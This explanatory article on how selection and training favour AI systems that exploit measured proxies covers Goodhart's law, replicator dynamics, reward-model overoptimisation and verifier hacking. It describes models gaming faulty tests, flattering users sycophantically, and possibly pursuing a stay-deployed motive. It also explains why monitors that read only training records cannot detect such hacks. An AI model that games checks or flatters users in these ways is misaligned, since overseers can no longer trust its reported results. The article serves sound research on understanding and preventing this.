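# How selection favours AI systems that exploit the incentives of the environment they are deployed in

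## Objectives, measures and selection

Selection effects in artificial intelligence are changes in AI systems' behaviour that arise because people and software keep, copy or retrain some systems more than others. These choices are usually based on a measured result. For example, a developer keeps the version of a chatbot that users rate highly, and a customer renews the subscription to a coding assistant whose programs pass their tests. Over many such choices, whatever raises the measured result becomes more common. Often that is better work, but sometimes it is behaviour that exploits the measurement or changes the people and data that the measurement comes from.

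### What people want and what they measure

The intended objective is what the people who build or use a system want from it. A computer can rarely calculate it directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Its owners want a clean office, but its software needs a number, so the designers give the robot a reward when its camera shows no mess. That reward is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the intended objective. The robot can increase it by cleaning, but also by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something opaque.

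A behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the intended objective is an exploit. Reward hacking is an exploit that a system learns or uses because it earns reward in training, in evaluation or after release. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes beyond careless design. One is that a system may perceive only part of its environment, as a cleaning robot does in an office, so any reward that depends on its perceptions is incomplete. Another is that even a well-defined reward comes from some physical sensor or circuit, and a capable enough system could interfere with it.

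The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart had written in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The cleaning robot's use of bleach may track the amount of cleaning quite well as long as nobody rewards it. If the designers do reward it, the robot can score as well by pouring bleach down the drain as by mopping. Bleach use is a result of cleaning, not a cause, so increasing it does not produce more cleaning. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this the causal form of the law in a classification that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. They distinguish it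 from cases in which the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, and from cases in which somebody games the proxy on purpose.

The proverbial form of Goodhart's law is too strong, since many targets remain useful measures. How much harm follows from targeting a measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. Targeting M is dangerous when the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality. Measure and goal are then negatively correlated among the highest values of M, and pushing M up further does damage.

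### Selection without a plan

A proxy matters only when people or software use it to decide what persists. Biology has a precise account of such processes. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. While these conditions hold, the population changes.

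The conditions for natural selection are general. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still come to make up most of the population. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the same reasoning to AI and argued that inheritance needs only some similarity between one version and the next. A model trained from scratch still inherits something from earlier models if its developer reuses an architecture, a dataset or a training environment.

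Fitness here means how much a variant's share grows in a round of selection, whatever the cause. Selection pressure is a narrower concept, meaning the tendency of a process that keeps and copies some variants more than others to raise the share of a particular trait. A variant's share can also grow by luck, without selection pressure for its traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that unequal reproduction alone does not distinguish selection from drift, because the variation may not have contributed to the difference in reproduction.

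Selection does not require a purpose, and an experiment shows how far a population can change without one. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents, all running Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task. Every round, the agents received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, and each earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote. An agent that began with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the outset, would go bankrupt in its fifth round. A program then replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

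After 25 rounds, average output had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Late prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In another market, where tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

No agent was told the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory of earlier rounds, and the model that reworded the prompts had no more information than the agents did. The rule paid more for short answers, not for wrong ones, but this model's short answers to hard sums tend to be wrong. In a control condition, where the program removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the collapse, so rewording alone is a poor explanation for the collapse. The experiment shows that a population of agents can become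 bad at its task without any of them aiming for that, though it is small and artificial, with one model, one kind of task and a link between length and accuracy that the experimenters knew about beforehand.

### The points at which selection acts

A commercial AI system undergoes selection at several points, most often through gradient updates. After a batch of attempts at a task, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, where attempts earn a numerical reward, the adjustment makes highly rewarded actions more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats this as selection among computations inside a single network, in which a circuit that made a rewarded action more likely gains influence over later behaviour. This is only loosely like breeding,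 because the algorithm increases a circuit's influence without copying it.

During training, developers save versions of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, and can test several and continue from the best. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets further training from a parent checkpoint as inheritance and benchmark performance as a source of selection pressure. This interpretation is plausible, but it underlies an abstract simulation and does not describe how any laboratory actually chose checkpoints.

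Before a release, developers may also run an A/B test, in which separate groups of users try different versions. An update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how an unwanted trait can get through testing. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. According to a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other changes that had each looked beneficial separately. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its offline evaluations, the tests it ran before release, had generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that the few users who tried the model liked it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the A/B tests tracked engagement time and thumbs up or down, so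 they measured a proxy even if the users' approval was sincere.

After release, customers do the selecting. Hendrycks observes that suppliers keep improving a product that sells and that competitors imitate it, as they did when TikTok's short clips proved popular. AI agents can also copy from one another without any change to their weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a memory store that every running instance of a model can read and write to, so the notes that persist there shape what later instances do.

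| Selection point | What varies | What people or software measure | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | Attempts at a task, and the computations behind them | Reward, such as tests passed or a score from another model | The adjusted weights |
| Choice of checkpoint | Saved versions of one network | Scores on benchmarks and in-house tests | The chosen weights, as the start of further training |
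| A/B test | Versions that different groups of users try | Engagement time, thumbs up or down | The better-scoring version and the changes that produced it |
| Release decision | Candidate models | Offline evaluations, safety tests, A/B results, experts' impressions | The released model, and the training methods behind it |
| Customers' choices | Competing products | Sales and usage | Money for successors, and designs that rivals imitate |
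| Copying by other agents | Prompts, strategies, notes in shared memory | Often no explicit score, only whether another agent reuses the text | The text itself |

These pressures can conflict. An exploit that earns reward in training can prevent a model's release if developers catch it in tests kept out of training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes unwanted behaviour as caught in a double bind for this reason, but an exploit that the tests miss still gets through. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that evolution by selection does not in itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Developers control reproduction closely until release, and much less closely once customers, rivals and other agents decide what spreads.

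### The advertising loop

A system can also alter the measure people use to judge it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a program that places adverts on a page. The intended objective is to show people useful adverts, and the proxy is the number of clicks. The program displays popular adverts in larger type, which draws more clicks to them.

Suppose that two adverts are equally useful and that each, in small type, averages 20 clicks per thousand views. On the first day, advert A happens to draw 23 and advert B 18, so the program puts A in larger type. If larger type brings any advert 50% more clicks, A will then average 30 and B 20. The first day's gap of five clicks was due to chance and would have tended to disappear, but the gap of ten persists because the program's choice of type size causes it. Anyone who still uses clicks to measure usefulness will wrongly conclude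 that A is 50% more useful than B.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs or scores that later shape the system. The loop runs through the deployment environment, meaning the users, data pipelines, software, other agents and markets that the system interacts with after release. Amodei and colleagues treat it as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal because part of the proxy amplifies itself. For example, an advert with one brief burst of popularity can become permanently dominant.

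No quality of advert A explains its rise, so the process has not selected for any quality in adverts. But selection can favour the rule for placing them. The page draws 50 clicks for every thousand views of each advert under the rule, up from 40 when both adverts were in small type. A company that compares placement rules by their clicks will therefore keep this one, although readers are seeing the same two adverts as before and neither has become more useful.

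The damage in this case is modest, and an engineer could easily fix the problem by comparing adverts only at equal type size. Amodei and colleagues expected companies to notice broken loops of this kind in testing, or to replace the system after losing some revenue. They worried more about systems that have complicated reward functions and act over long periods.

### Whether an exploit is available, favoured or wanted

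"The system is trying to cheat" is a much stronger claim than "the system could score well by cheating", though people easily move from the second to the first in conversation. Suppose a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and a faulty test accepts a program that prints the expected answer without computing it. This flaw in the tests makes an exploit available even if no model ever uses it, and anyone can confirm that by writing such a program.

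Selection favours the exploit only if some version of the model discovers it, it improves the score on balance across the points at which people and software choose, and the behaviour carries over to later versions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. An incentive can stay hidden until a learning process with more capacity or experience reveals it. Evidence of selection requires a comparison, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues made, with a control group in which variants persist at random.

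A system's success under selection does not show that it wants the exploit. Hendrycks argues that selection will tend to produce selfish AI systems, but he uses "selfish" to describe only their behaviour. He compares them to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any malice, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The arithmetic agents cannot have shortened their answers for profit, since they did not know they could gain any. Even *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" to summarise and predict a system's decisions, and does not claim that anything inside the network has the form of a motive.

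A model that games faulty tests may have a narrow habit that operates only in coding tasks, or it may have fitness-seeking motives, a hypothesised family aimed at scoring well, being reinforced or being deployed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motive. Developers could try to tell the motives apart by credibly offering a model high reward for something plainly harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward will accept, but one that seeks to stay in use has reason to refuse, and may then look just like a model with the motives its developers intended.

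## Why selecting on a measured score favours exploitation

How fast an exploit spreads depends on how common it already is, how much it adds to the score, and how strongly the score determines which variants people and software copy. The motive behind the exploit makes no difference. Two equations from evolutionary theory describe this process. The replicator rule gives the change in each variant's share of the population, and the Price equation gives the resulting change in the average of any trait, including one that nobody measures.

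### The replicator rule and the Price equation

Suppose a population contains several kinds of variant. Kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, earns a score sᵢ and has a true value vᵢ, meaning how well it serves the intended objective. Suppose also that every variant leaves copies in proportion to its score. Kind i then leaves copies in proportion to pᵢsᵢ, and the whole population leaves copies in proportion to the sum of these products, which is the mean score s̄. Dividing one by the other gives the replicator rule:

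new share = old share × score / mean score, or pᵢ′ = pᵢsᵢ / s̄

A kind of AI system becomes more common if its measured score is above the mean and less common if it is below, whatever its true value.

The effect on true value follows in two steps. Before the round, mean true value v̄ is the sum of pᵢvᵢ. After the round, it is the sum of pᵢsᵢvᵢ divided by s̄. Subtracting v̄ gives

change in mean true value = (mean of s × v − s̄ × v̄) / s̄ = Cov(s, v) / s̄

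The covariance Cov(s, v) is negative when variants with above-average scores tend to have below-average true value. Scores here are positive, so mean true value falls in exactly the rounds where the covariance is negative. Replacing v with s in the same formula turns the covariance into the variance of the scores, which cannot be negative, so the mean score never falls, even in rounds where mean true value does.

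The full Price equation adds a transmission term, which covers changes in the variants themselves between parent and copy. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a mean trait θ as Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ), where w is a variant's growth factor, scaled to average 1, and the second term is the transmission term. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, rewording prompts caused such changes. The short formula omits this term because it assumes faithful copying. Retraining does alter the variants, and those changes could offset the loss of true value or add to it.

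Copying in proportion to score is also an assumption. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) calculates fitness from the actual numbers in two successive generations, and fitness measured this way need not follow the score. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring model selects much more strongly than the replicator rule does, while one who gives the score little weight selects more weakly. The strength of selection under the rule also depends on the score's scale. A score of 0.90 is 50% higher than 0.60, but adding 10 to every score reduces that advantage to about 3%. The rule therefore helps explain the mechanism, but it is a poor way to predict how many rounds a real exploit would need to spread.

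### A population with 2% exploiters

Suppose 98% of variants are ordinary, with a score and a true value of 0.60, and 2% are exploiters, with a score of 0.90 and a true value of 0.20. The mean score is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.606, so one round of selection in proportion to score raises the exploiters' share to 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.606, or 2.97%. The covariance of score and true value is −0.00235. Dividing this by the mean score shows that mean true value falls by 0.0039, which few people would notice.

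Every round multiplies the ratio of exploiters to ordinary variants by 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Ten rounds multiply it by about 58, from 1:49 to slightly more than 1:1.

| Rounds completed | Exploiters' share | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.606 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.609 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 13.4% | 0.640 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 54.1% | 0.762 | 0.384 |
| 15 | 89.9% | 0.870 | 0.240 |
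| 20 | 98.5% | 0.896 | 0.206 |

The score improves in all twenty rounds while mean true value falls, by 0.004 in the first round and by 0.040 in the tenth. The fall is largest in the middle rounds because the covariance depends on having plenty of both kinds of system to choose between.

The ordinary variants in this example are identical, so selecting among them cannot raise true value. Suppose instead that half of them score 0.50 and are worth 0.50, while the other half score 0.70 and are worth 0.70. The population starts with the same mean score (0.606) and mean true value (0.592), but the covariance between score and true value is now positive. Mean true value rises to 0.621 by the fourth round as the weak variants disappear, then falls to 0.532 by the tenth, when exploiters make up 33% of the population. The exploiters gain share in every round, including the four in which mean true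 value rises, so a rise in true value is not evidence that exploits are absent.

The rule also means that selection cannot favour an exploit that no variant has discovered, since its share is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a mathematical treatment of how language models choose their next token, proves for the continuous form of the rule that an option with no initial share never acquires one. A single exploiter can also die out by chance. In a population of 50 variants, if a program draws each successor at random with odds proportional to score, the lone exploiter has about a 22% chance of leaving no copy in the first round.

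### Lucky scores

A variant can also score well by chance, and selecting a lucky variant has different consequences from selecting one that exploits the test. For example, a developer might test 100 models on 100 questions each and keep the best. If every model would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the winner will probably score around 72%. Its expected score on new questions is still 60%. The developer has overestimated the model, but the choice is no worse than a random one, because the models are equally good and the covariance of score and true value is therefore zero.

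An exploiter that scores 0.90 because the test is faulty will score about 0.90 again on new questions with the same fault. Its advantage therefore compounds from round to round, while an advantage from luck does not carry over. Frank's equation gives luck a separate noise term with a mean of zero, so it does not move the average trait in any consistent direction.

Repeating the test exposes luck, but exposing an exploit requires a different kind of measurement, such as having an expert read the code. Luck and exploits are harder to tell apart when a developer uses the same 100 questions in every round. A model whose quirks happen to suit those questions keeps its advantage and passes it on, so the advantage spreads as an exploit would. Similarly, in the advertising example, larger type made the advantage from one advert's lucky first day permanent.

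### From populations to training

The same mathematics applies inside a single network, with probabilities in place of shares. A language model in training follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Usually, the network computes a number called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

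As the steps of the replicator rule become very small, the rule turns into the replicator equation, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), apart from a factor that only affects speed. Policy-gradient training also moves in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on how the length of a step is measured. The ordinary gradient uses how far the parameters move, and the natural gradient uses how much the probabilities change.

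Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a softmax over fixed options under the natural gradient and the ordinary gradient. Under the natural gradient, each logit rises at a rate equal to its option's reward, sᵢ. The logarithm of the option's probability, pᵢ, then rises at the rate sᵢ − s̄, where s̄ is the mean reward, which is the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, the logit changes at the rate pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄). This describes the logits rather than the probabilities, so it is not the replicator equation, though it looks like it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes the resemblance.

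Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the ordinary gradient multiplies each change by the option's current probability, so rare options gain very slowly. For an exploit that starts at 2% with the rewards used above, the ordinary gradient initially raises the odds about 25 times more slowly than the natural gradient does at the same step size, and takes about seven times as long to bring the exploit to a share of 54%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient still eventually eliminates every option with less than the highest reward.

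A learner that is slow to take up rare options can also be slow to recover when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues simulated a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, a learner using the ordinary gradient rarely played tails, and it was slow to start playing tails again. Similarly, fixing a faulty test midway through training may not quickly restore the honest behaviour that the fault had made rare.

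The two gradients also differ when two options tie for the highest reward, for example when an exploit scores exactly as well as honest work. The replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, while the ordinary gradient widens it in favour of whichever was more common at the start.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can select among whole patterns of behaviour inside one model. They trained Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, to imitate two personas on the same multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The trained model replied as each persona about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and gave no reward for the names.

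The Alice persona took over almost completely. Accuracy on questions with label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. In a version with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on label A and fell from 44% to zero on label B. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected a persona that refused half of them. Because the researchers had planted both personas, the experiment shows that this kind of selection can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

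The parallel also has more general versions. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) treats evolution as a form of gradient ascent whose measure of distance comes from the variation in the population. Frank brings natural selection, the ordinary gradient and several other algorithms under one formula, in which change equals a force multiplied by a measure of distance, plus bias and noise. He describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It can help organise an account of a training run, but it cannot predict that the run will favour an exploit.

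### Where training and selection differ

Copying one model doesn't change the others, but responses within a single network share parameters. An update that makes one response more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of its other responses, including those to prompts that weren't used in training. As a result, an exploit that earns reward on coding tasks may become more common on other tasks where it earns none. For the same reason, training on honest tasks can make an exploit less likely.

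Model selection and gradient training also differ in what they reward. A developer who keeps a model keeps all of its traits, so a harmful trait can spread because it is in the same model as a useful one. Gradient training is more precise because it is meant to reward particular actions, though it has to estimate what each action contributed. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, follows a replicator equation in continuous time, with estimated action values in place of fitness. If the algorithm overestimates an action's value, that action will become more probable until the estimate improves.

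Training often ignores the long-term effects of a model's replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model against a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that many such methods treat every prompt as an independent problem. A reply that makes a user more likely to come back next week therefore gets no extra reward. But a company that compares products by subscription renewals does take the user's return into account. Market selection can therefore favour slow exploits, such as fostering dependence, that this kind of training cannot reward. Conversely, a trick that wins over raters in a single reply may drive customers away over several months.

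A single fluke matters more when a company chooses among a handful of candidate models than it does in a training run, which averages over many sampled responses. But averaging does not reduce errors that raters or tests make consistently.

Designers can also intervene in ways that the replicator rule leaves out, and Liu and colleagues describe the usual one, a penalty on moving too far from a reference model. Training maximises expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the 2% example, the exploit would settle at about 5% if τ is 0.3 and at about 29% if τ is 0.1, instead of taking over. The penalty holds back real improvements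 to the same degree, because it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

All of this assumes that a variant's score stays the same as the population changes. When scores depend on what other systems do, the mean score may not rise. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which the replicator equation produces cycles. The theory of performative prediction covers another case, in which scores shift because a system changes the people it serves.

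### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Exploiters in the 2% example scored higher than honest variants. But in much of the training for mathematics and coding, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and every accepted answer earns the same reward, so an exploit can at best score the same as a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the case where the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks.

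Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Its rate of change is (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt, so correctness falls whenever

p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt

The left side is the loss from hacks displacing correct answers among those accepted, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70%. If the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 35%, correctness improves from 42% to 45.5%. If the hacked share rises to 45%, correctness falls to 38.5%, even though the reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

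In this setting, correct answers and hacks earn equal reward, so under the pure replicator equation they grow at the same relative rate while rejected answers decline. Hacks therefore remain a constant share of accepted answers, and correctness rises with acceptance. Any growth in that share must come from differences between actual training and the equation.

The ordinary gradient's tie-breaking effect is one such departure. Moya and colleagues give the simplest case, a softmax over one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, in which the hacked share grows if the hack is already more common than the correct answer and shrinks if it is less common.

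In a real network, answers share parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely can also affect the others. Each group of answers (correct, hacked and rejected) has a direction of parameter change that raises its log-probability fastest. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when the sum of two quantities is positive. The first, which they call hack bias, is q multiplied by the squared distance between the directions for hacked and correct answers. It is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. The second, which they call leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacked answers over correct ones.

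Hacking therefore does not grow when leakage is negative and at least as large in magnitude as hack bias. That could happen if learning to give correct answers also taught the model to avoid the shortcut, and it is easiest when hacks are rare. The hacked share also stays constant if the directions for hacks and correct answers coincide. Even when the hacked share grows, correctness can keep improving if acceptance rises fast enough.

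Experiments on simple one-step decision problems produced all of these patterns. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, much as true value did in the example with weak, strong and exploiting variants. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% used the hack and 40% were answers the verifier rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts,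 although only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the researchers had supplied both the loophole and practice in using it, the experiment shows how completely training can amplify an existing hack but doesn't measure how readily a model would discover one.

A developer could not have detected the failure from the reward. Moya and colleagues imagine two training runs with the same verifier, prompts and random choices. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are hacks. The verifier gives the same responses in both, so the training records are identical and a monitor that reads only those records cannot tell the runs apart. Detecting hacks requires outside information, such as knowledge of the task or audits that properly check accepted answers.

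The theorems assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and exact, continuous gradient steps. If the verifier does reject some correct answers, correctness can also change because the number of wrongly rejected answers rises or falls.

### When evaluation covers only part of quality

An evaluation can distort behaviour even if no variant has a distinct trick for exploiting it. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a result showing that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this result to AI systems. Wang and Huang assume that the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of the dimensions that matter, that the system responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite.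 They conclude that the system will put too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation omits, whatever the training method.

In this model, a quantity λ between 0 and 1 measures how far evaluation, rather than the intended objective, drives the system's behaviour. If a dimension has true importance w and evaluation rewards it with weight r, the system acts as though the dimension's importance were λr + (1 − λ)w. If evaluation omits the dimension, r = 0 and this becomes only (1 − λ)w.

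For example, suppose a system divides one unit of effort between accuracy, which evaluators check, and clarity, which they do not. Both have importance 1, the reward weight on accuracy is also 1, and effort e produces quality √e. An equal split gives the highest total quality, 1.414. If λ is 0.5, the system gives clarity half its proper weight and puts 80% of its effort into accuracy, which lowers total quality to 1.342. This distortion is an equilibrium in the sense that the system cannot increase its own weighted total by changing the split.

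"Reward hacking" here means falling short of an ideal, a much weaker condition than the fall in true value that Moya and colleagues study. The loss in the example is 5%. A system with 20% more effort to spend and the same distortion would reach 1.470, better than the original ideal. If λ is 0.05, the loss shrinks to 0.03%. The theorem shows that some distortion exists whenever λ is above zero, but the size of the distortion depends on numbers that somebody would have to measure.

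Some of Wang and Huang's assumptions are also less secure than they suggest. They count an evaluator that gives a single overall score as covering one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But if that score weighted every dimension by its true importance, maximising it would produce the ideal allocation. The result therefore depends on whether the weights are right, rather than on how many numbers the evaluator reports. In practice the weights will never be exactly right, so the warning still applies, but its force depends on how wrong they are.

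Dimensions of quality can also improve together. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the evaluation checks only one of the two. This reduces the distortion but may not remove it. A loss is also avoidable in some cases that the theorem is meant to cover. If the ideal allocation gives no effort to an omitted dimension, the system can reach that ideal despite the evaluation.

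One argument is that hacking becomes more severe without limit as AI agents acquire more tools, because evaluation covers a shrinking share of the dimensions of quality. Each tool adds a dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluation team that can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. The share covered tends towards zero if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

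The further step from low coverage to severe distortion does not follow from Wang and Huang's theorem. Suppose all dimensions are equally important, λ is 0.5, effort produces quality as before, and the reward weight on each covered dimension equals its true importance. The loss is then 5.1% when evaluation covers half of the dimensions and only 0.5% when it covers a hundredth of them, because the reward has little influence on the overall allocation at such low coverage. If the total reward weight instead stays constant and concentrates on the few dimensions that remain covered, the loss rises from 11% at half coverage to 80% at a hundredth. So the danger in giving agents more tools depends less on how many dimensions go unchecked than on how heavily developers reward the few they can check. Wang and Huang propose testing their claim by giving one base model increasingly large sets of tools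 and measuring quality on the dimensions that evaluation omits, but they report no experiments.

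## What training on a measured objective produces

Researchers can measure how large such distortions are in training experiments, because they can set both the proxy and the intended objective and track how far performance on the two diverges. The earliest careful measurements concern reward models, which model people's preferences and supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

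### When a reward model stops tracking quality

Collecting human judgments at every step of such an experiment would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the intended objective. They used the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and measured the quality of its responses with the gold model.

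Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers call this overoptimisation.

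Simple formulas fit the gold score closely. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that d measures how far optimisation has moved the model. Then

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

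Larger proxies and more comparison data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more, at least between the two sizes compared. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

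Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy is the sum of true quality and such noise, and that true quality is also normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall requires either a different kind of noise, such as the thick-tailed errors discussed earlier, or another form of Goodhart's law.

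The experiment also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given distance from the original model, the score was no better than without it. The penalty worked like stopping training early, which is useful only if the developer knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

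A gold model only approximates human judgment, and a proxy that learns from it may have the same flaws. But the pattern has also appeared in other set-ups. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. One feature the models learned to exaggerate was answer length, and smaller models exaggerated it more. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

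Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its feedback. They derived a new law that accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It holds for best-of-n sampling and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities directly. The decline is therefore predictable when there is a gold standard to compare the proxy with, but developers of commercial systems have none for most of what they want.

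### How often current models cheat

Much current training for coding and agent tasks replaces the reward model with a verifier, usually a set of tests that the work has to pass. This removes the reward model's errors of judgement, but a system may be able to pass by looking up the answer or interfering with the verifier. Evaluators usually call such exploits cheating, without implying that the system intends to deceive, and several groups have measured how often released models attempt them.

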